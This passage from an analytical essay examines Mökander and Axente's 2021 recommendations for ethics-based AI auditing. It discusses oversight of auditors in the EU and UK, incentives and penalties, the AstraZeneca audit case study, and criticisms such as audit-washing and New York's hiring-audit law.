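Mökander and Axente also suggest using the AI Act's existing structure, in which a national authority designates outside assessors but carries out no assessments itself. Governments could instead extend the mandates of bodies that already oversee particular industries. A financial regulator understands credit and has powers over lenders, which a new body would lack. But an audit firm with clients in banking, medicine and recruitment might need three approvals under three sets of rules, and a general-purpose language model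 belongs to no single industry. Mökander and Axente do not choose between the two options.

The EU has set up a structure only for legal assessments. The rules on notified bodies have applied since August 2025, but Article 95 of the AI Act gives those bodies no role in checking voluntary codes.

In Britain, the government considered three ways to assure the quality of AI auditors and similar firms:

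- **Certifying processes**, such as a firm's method for a bias audit. This is closest to what Mökander and Axente proposed.
- **Accrediting firms** that can show they are competent and impartial.
- **Certifying or registering individuals**, as in established professions.

The UK government chose to start by certifying individuals. It judged that certifying processes would be slow and expensive for small firms, and noted that certifying cybersecurity products under one international scheme took six months to a year on average. Many assurance services are also tailored to each client, and methods are still changing, so a certificate might imply a consensus that does not exist. These are strong practical objections to the 2021 proposal, at least for now. Certifying individuals avoids some of them, but it does not prevent a well-qualified auditor from working for a firm that depends on one large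 client.

The first steps are modest. *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, from BCS, the UK's professional body for computing, describes a group set up in June 2026 for an initial year. The group will write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for the profession, and map the information that assurance firms need. Its members include UKAS, the national accreditation service, but the group cannot authorise or discipline auditors. The later steps are less certain, because the government's website now marks the 2025 roadmap as published by a previous government.

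The closest existing counterpart to the proposed body comes from international standards. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for organisations that audit and certify AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. In September 2025 UKAS was piloting accreditation for such certifiers. Under this arrangement a national body examines the certifiers, who in turn examine companies. This is much as Mökander and Axente imagined, but it covers only management systems.

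The UK's AI Security Institute has a different role, since it tests advanced models itself, but it also shows the weakness of relying on consent. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that the institute cannot legally compel companies to share their models, so it depends on their goodwill.

### Incentives for audits and penalties for false claims

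Mökander and Axente's sixth recommendation is that governments make voluntary audits more attractive by rewarding demonstrable achievements. They mention tax breaks, help with publishing audit results, and public lists of organisations that meet particular standards. In the example above, a tax break worth more than £80,000 would make the lender's audit worthwhile. A public list would cost the government less, but it would work only if customers or investors paid attention to it.

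Britain's £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund supports the development of new assurance tools, which could eventually make audits cheaper, but it does not reward companies for being audited.

American policy has relied more on obligation and political pressure. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026), describes an Illinois law as the first in any US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. These audits will be legally required, so they fall outside ethics-based auditing as Mökander and Axente define it. The use of outside auditors under the White House accord of September 2026 is closer to their definition, because the companies agreed to it voluntarily. But the agreed audits cover safety and internal controls, and an auditor could complete one without checking whether a company treats decision-subjects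 fairly.

The seventh recommendation concerns accountability. Mökander and Axente want businesses and regulators to cooperate, and they distinguish holding someone accountable from blaming them. But they also think people follow rules more readily when those who deliberately break them face a proportionate response. A company that publishes inaccurate, incomplete or misleading information about its systems could therefore face a fine or lose its licence to operate in a sector.

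Mökander and Axente use an analogy from EU food labelling to argue that a voluntary practice can carry such penalties. A producer may choose whether to use meat, but may not label a meat product as vegetarian. Likewise, a company could decline an audit without penalty, but would face sanctions if it claimed to have passed one that never took place. The analogy works on this point, because honesty about participation can be compulsory even when participation is voluntary. The threat of a fine would also make ethics bluewashing more costly.

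The comparison with food law is less helpful for deciding which claims are false. An inspector can test a sausage for meat, but has no comparable test for the claim that a loan model is fair. Even the 2011 food regulation (No 1169/2011, miscited in the article as No 1168) does not define "vegetarian" and leaves the matter to later Commission rules. Penalties would be easiest to apply to factual statements, such as who performed an audit, which principles they used and what they found. Mökander later warned in his thesis that, without shared definitions, outsiders can hardly verify that a system "has been audited", and that the claim may give them a false sense of security.

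Penalties for *incomplete* information might also lead careful companies to publish nothing. If the lender publishes its audit but omits the 9-point gap, it risks a fine, while a competitor that publishes no audit does not. A standard format listing what every published audit must include would reduce the risk, so the seventh recommendation depends heavily on the third.

The AI Act contains similar penalties, but for a narrower purpose. The 2021 draft allowed fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for supplying incorrect information to authorities or notified bodies. The Act adopted in 2024 lowered the limit to €7.5 million or 1%. Neither version covers what a company tells an ethics-based auditor or prints in a brochure. Consumer law in the EU already prohibits misleading commercial claims, so part of what Mökander and Axente wanted may need better enforcement more than new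 legislation.

### Governments as examples and as customers

The last recommendation is that political leaders endorse ethics-based auditing and apply it themselves. Mökander and Axente suggest that governments audit the systems used in the public sector and include ethics-based criteria when they buy new ones.

The case for auditing public systems is stronger than the one the article makes. The argument from public reason, which applies to private companies only by analogy, applies directly when a government decides who receives a benefit. A person refused a benefit also has nowhere else to apply, unlike a rejected borrower, who can try another lender.

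Procurement gives governments influence over private companies too. A public authority can make an independent audit a condition of a contract, so a supplier that wants the work must agree to one even though no law requires it. An earlier British plan was less demanding. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the government intended to build a free self-assessment tool, AI Management Essentials, into its procurement policy. The tool offers companies a baseline of good organisational practice, but suppliers complete it without an auditor. The buyer would still have to trust the answers or pay someone to verify them.

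## How the paper has been cited, tested and criticised

Researchers have cited the article less often than Mökander's best-known papers on auditing. Rankless' 2026 profile page *Jakob Mökander*, which draws on the OpenAlex database, lists 21 citations for it, compared with 53 for the AstraZeneca case study, 93 for the journal version of the paper on language models, and 114 for a five-page 2021 introduction to ethics-based auditing. These figures count only citations from papers that have themselves been cited. Across all of Mökander's work, 582 of about 1,100 citations meet that condition, so the article's full total may be around 40.

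### How other works use it

Angshuman Kaushik published a favourable summary of Mökander and Axente's article for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a non-profit, on 5 November 2021, nine days after the article appeared online. Kaushik lists its eleven intervention points and eight recommendations, calls the approach "very holistic", and repeats without question the claim that an audit would add no layers of governance.

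Mökander and Floridi (2022) cite the article once, in passing, in their AstraZeneca study, *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, to support the point that audits of processes, organisational units and technical systems complement each other.

Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki (2024), in *Ethics-based AI auditing*, reviewed 93 studies published before March 2022. They found that Mökander and Axente's paper discusses seven of the eight ethical principles in the literature, all except privacy. They class the paper as useful to developers, auditors and regulators, and cite it for the point that people tend to dismiss an audit if its methods are not open and honest. They describe its main output as the conditions under which audits can be feasible and effective, but leave the intervention points out of that description.

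None of these three works tests or disputes the list of intervention points. They cite the article mainly as general support for auditing, though others among the perhaps 40 works may engage with the list more closely.

### The AstraZeneca audit

Mökander and Floridi's study of AstraZeneca comes closest to testing the article's ideas. They followed the drug company for 12 months as it prepared for and underwent an ethics-based audit. AstraZeneca had more than 76,000 employees and used AI to search for new drugs, analyse medical images and sort reports of side effects. In November 2020 its board published five principles, under which its use of data and AI was to be private and secure; explainable and transparent; fair; accountable; and human-centric and socially beneficial.

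The company then wrote a compliance document that broke each principle into more concrete commitments, and an online playbook for staff who develop or use AI. It also set up a board to review high-risk uses and an internal advisory service. The audit followed in the last quarter of 2021. AstraZeneca's internal audit department coordinated it, and an outside firm carried it out.

The auditors assessed the company's overall governance and examined selected AI projects in more depth. They interviewed decision-makers and read sample documents, but did not review source code, datasets or model outputs. One participant said, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" Mökander and Floridi joined weekly meetings, observed the auditors questioning staff, and interviewed 18 people for one to two hours each, some more than once.

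The preparations and the audit touched on several of the intervention points, including codes of conduct, review committees, staff training and product development. The audit did not include output monitoring.

AstraZeneca struggled to decide which systems its principles applied to. Its internal auditors feared that a narrow definition of AI would let risks go unnoticed, while some managers and statisticians feared that a broad one would impose new rules on long-established methods. "We are not doing any AI projects," one manager objected, describing the work as large-scale analytics using standard statistical techniques.

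The company stopped trying to define AI and listed examples instead. An automated test that helps assign patients to arms of a clinical trial is in scope, but a statistical test that a researcher runs while analysing data is not. Systems in scope count as low, medium or high risk, depending on the dangers they pose and how far they make decisions without human judgement.

These examples helped developers work out whether the principles applied to their own system, but they did not give the company an inventory of all its systems. The auditors therefore depended on the business to identify projects for the in-depth reviews. An outside firm would have the same problem, because a department could still put forward its best-run project, though Mökander and Floridi do not report that any did. The eleven intervention points do not include an inventory, although an auditor without one cannot be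 sure of applying the other questions to the riskiest systems.

**Harmonising standards.** AstraZeneca's business areas operate independently. The research division builds many of its own AI systems and relies on a central data office, while the commercial division mostly uses analytics software as a tool for other work and manages its data locally. Research staff associated risk mainly with patients, while commercial staff associated it mainly with money and contracts.

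Mökander and Floridi recommend using the same procedures everywhere to check compliance, but adapting the open-ended questions about risk to each area. An auditor using the 2021 list would therefore have to ask each division many of the questions separately, because a single answer about "the organisation's" training or reporting channels would hide differences between divisions.

**Managing internal change.** The company took more than six months to formulate its principles and another year to embed them. People in some parts of the company had still not heard of the compliance document during the audit, so publishing a code, the second intervention point, had clearly not been enough.

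The approaching audit motivated managers to discuss the principles with their teams and gave business areas a reason to develop suitable procedures. This supports the claim that an audit can influence an organisation through its existing structures, although the influence came partly from the prospect of being audited. One interviewee worried that preparing for the audit was distracting the team from the audit's purpose.

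The auditors asked open questions, such as what evidence could show that a system is fair, rather than using yes-or-no checklists. Mökander and Floridi found that the audit was most fruitful when the auditors and the company's experts discussed different ways of measuring a model's properties. Nobody measured whether any system became fairer or safer as a result of the audit.

Mökander and Floridi accept that auditing processes has a limit. Such an audit can verify what a company says about its quality management, but it cannot establish what effects a self-learning system has over time. This limit supports the 2021 article's call for continuous monitoring. It also means a company could do well on all seven organisational points while its software treated people badly.

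The AstraZeneca study also exposed a gap in the 2021 article's list of intervention points for company audits, which leaves out purchasing. AstraZeneca's compliance document called for robust, inclusive training data, but neither the company nor its auditors could fully see how outside vendors had trained their systems. One employee had tried to get a partner's data and failed. If a company audits only the systems it builds itself, its staff may also have a reason to send sensitive projects to outside partners. Mökander and Floridi therefore want companies to add ethical criteria to their purchasing procedures and contracts, which the 2021 article recommends for governments.

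### What the audit cost and who funded the study

The audit lasted 14 weeks and took around 2,000 person-hours, roughly one employee's working year, even though it was fairly light and involved no technical tests. About four full-time staff had also worked on AI governance during 2020 and 2021. These costs are small for a company with annual revenue of $26 billion, but even a quarter of those hours would be a serious expense for the twelve-person start-up in the earlier example.

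The study gives mixed support to the claim that auditing need not add layers of governance. Mökander and Floridi found that procedures that duplicate existing ones are unlikely to work because staff may see them as unnecessary, which is a good reason to build on what a company already has. But AstraZeneca already had processes for data, quality and safety, and it still created a review board and an advisory service.

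AstraZeneca also funded Mökander's doctorate through a studentship at Oxford, and this relationship gave the researchers access to the company. Mökander and Floridi acknowledge that such funding can put pressure on researchers to produce findings the company wants to hear. They describe several safeguards:

- They told everyone involved that they were independent researchers and that their work would be "constructively critical".
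- The Oxford Internet Institute's research ethics committee approved the study.
- They informed participants in every meeting about their presence and its purpose.
- They compared what employees told them with other sources.

These safeguards are reasonable, but they do not let outsiders check the findings. The researchers took notes instead of recording the interviews, and they signed a non-disclosure agreement with the audit firm. They did report facts that were awkward for AstraZeneca, such as some employees not knowing about the compliance document, which is somewhat reassuring. The funding is a bigger concern for the study's more general conclusion that businesses have "clear incentives" to adopt effective audits. Mökander and Floridi support this conclusion partly with the claim that a software bug can cost up to 15 times more to fix in testing than in design. That figure concerns ordinary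 bugs, and the study did not measure any savings at AstraZeneca.

### Evidence from beyond one company

Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez (2024) interviewed 34 people involved in AI ethics auditing in seven countries for *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*. They found that audits followed much the same stages as financial audits, but were weak on involving stakeholders, measuring success and reporting to outsiders. These findings deserve some weight because people who work in auditing have little reason to exaggerate its faults.

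The three weaknesses affect different parts of the 2021 proposal. Stakeholder consultation is one of the eleven intervention points, and without it an auditor may never hear from decision-subjects. If nobody measures success, a company cannot tell whether the audit was worth its cost. Weak external reporting undermines the argument from public reason, because decision-subjects never see the justifications. AstraZeneca's audit had the same limitation, because it was intended for the company's own decision-makers.

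The literature review by Laine and colleagues suggests that research on auditing has been narrow too. They selected 140 studies of AI auditing from 3,331 search results and from reference lists, and classed 93 as ethics-based. More than 80 of the 93 discussed fairness or related ideas such as bias, while none discussed sustainability, dignity or solidarity. They think researchers focus on bias because it suits formal measurement and technical fixes. They conclude that the field is not yet mature, especially in its treatment of organisations and society.

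They were also surprised to find that none of the studies was aimed at managers. The article on intervention points comes closer than most, since managers control the codes, bonuses and reporting channels it recommends that auditors examine. The review covers only academic work published before March 2022 and does not examine how organisations carry out audits, so it cannot show whether practice was equally narrow.

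### The risks Mökander and Axente concede

Mökander and Axente themselves acknowledge six risks. Three concern companies that misuse ethics for their own purposes. The other three are familiar problems in regulating risk and could affect even an honest audit. The table pairs each risk with the part of their proposal that best addresses it.

| Risk | What it means | Answer in the 2021 proposal |
|---|---|---|
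| Ethics shopping | Choosing or adapting principles to justify existing behaviour | The auditor uses principles set out in advance |
| Ethics bluewashing | Making unsubstantiated ethical claims | Independent auditors, published results and penalties for misleading information |
| Ethics lobbying | Using self-governance to delay or avoid legislation | Audits supplement the law, and courts keep ultimate responsibility for enforcing it |
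| Tunnel vision | Pursuing one goal so far that others suffer | The auditor examines the whole sociotechnical system and combines several kinds of audit |
| Random agenda selection | Letting chance or publicity decide which risks get attention | No clear reply |
| Inconsistency | Treating similar risks differently | Common measures and reporting formats, with a body to oversee auditors |

The paper's answer to ethics shopping is weak. Fixing the principles in advance stops a company from changing them halfway through an audit, but the company can still choose principles it already satisfies or word them so loosely that it can hardly fail. AstraZeneca, for instance, promises to "endeavour to use robust, inclusive datasets". An auditor can ask what the company did to obtain better data, but a poor dataset would not by itself show that the company had broken its promise. The auditor could at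 least report that a principle is too vague to check.

Ethics lobbying is harder for an auditor to prevent because it takes place outside the audit. A company might undergo a good audit and then cite it as evidence that a new law is unnecessary, an argument that only legislators can reject.

The lack of a reply on random agenda selection matters more after the AstraZeneca study. If the business suggests which projects to audit, it may favour those that are well known or have cooperative managers. The risk classifications that Mökander and Axente want from governments would help, but only if the company also had a list of its systems to classify. The auditor could then examine every high-risk system and a random sample of the rest.

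### Objections to audits that companies commission

Much of the outside criticism concerns auditing in general, not this article. In the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (November 2022), Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu warn that poorly defined audits can give false assurance. A company can then take credit for being audited even when the scrutiny was slight.

After an audit like AstraZeneca's, a company could truthfully announce that independent experts had reviewed its use of AI, and many readers would wrongly assume the experts had tested the software. The penalties Mökander and Axente propose might cover such an announcement, but only if companies had to disclose whether anyone had tested the systems.

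Requiring audits by law does not by itself stop auditors from depending on their clients. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires an independent bias audit of automated tools that "substantially assist" in hiring, such as those that sift CVs, but leaves the employers who use them to commission it. The audit compares outcomes by race and sex, and employers must publish the results.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, and the American institute Data & Society carried out a qualitative study of this system in late 2023. They found that the law did not clearly define which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor, and that auditors had difficulty getting data. The law had removed two weaknesses of ethics-based auditing, because employers could not lawfully refuse an audit or keep the results private. The remaining problems arose because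 the law left too much for employers and auditors to interpret.

These findings strengthen the case for the independent body that Mökander and Axente recommend, since it could decide who qualifies as an auditor. They also suggest that the body would need powers the article does not give it. It would have to secure access to data, and perhaps assign auditors to companies so that an auditor's income did not depend on pleasing the client.

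A more fundamental objection applies to the article's definition of ethics-based auditing. Laine and colleagues call that definition deontological, meaning that it concerns duties and rules, because the auditor checks whether behaviour is consistent with principles. They contrast it with that of Brown, Davidovic and Hasan (2021), who want an ethical audit to begin with a system's negative effects on people's rights and interests. Laine and colleagues adopt the principle-based approach for their own review, so they do not present the contrast as a criticism.

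Auditing a lender against its own principles still has a weakness. Suppose those principles mention only equal approval rates. An auditor could confirm that the gap between two groups was within the lender's 5-point limit while the system was approving loans that many borrowers in both groups could not afford. Mökander and Axente partly avoid this problem by including impact audits, which might reveal the missed payments. But if the lender had never promised to protect borrowers from unaffordable debt, the auditor could report the harm but could not fail the lender for it.
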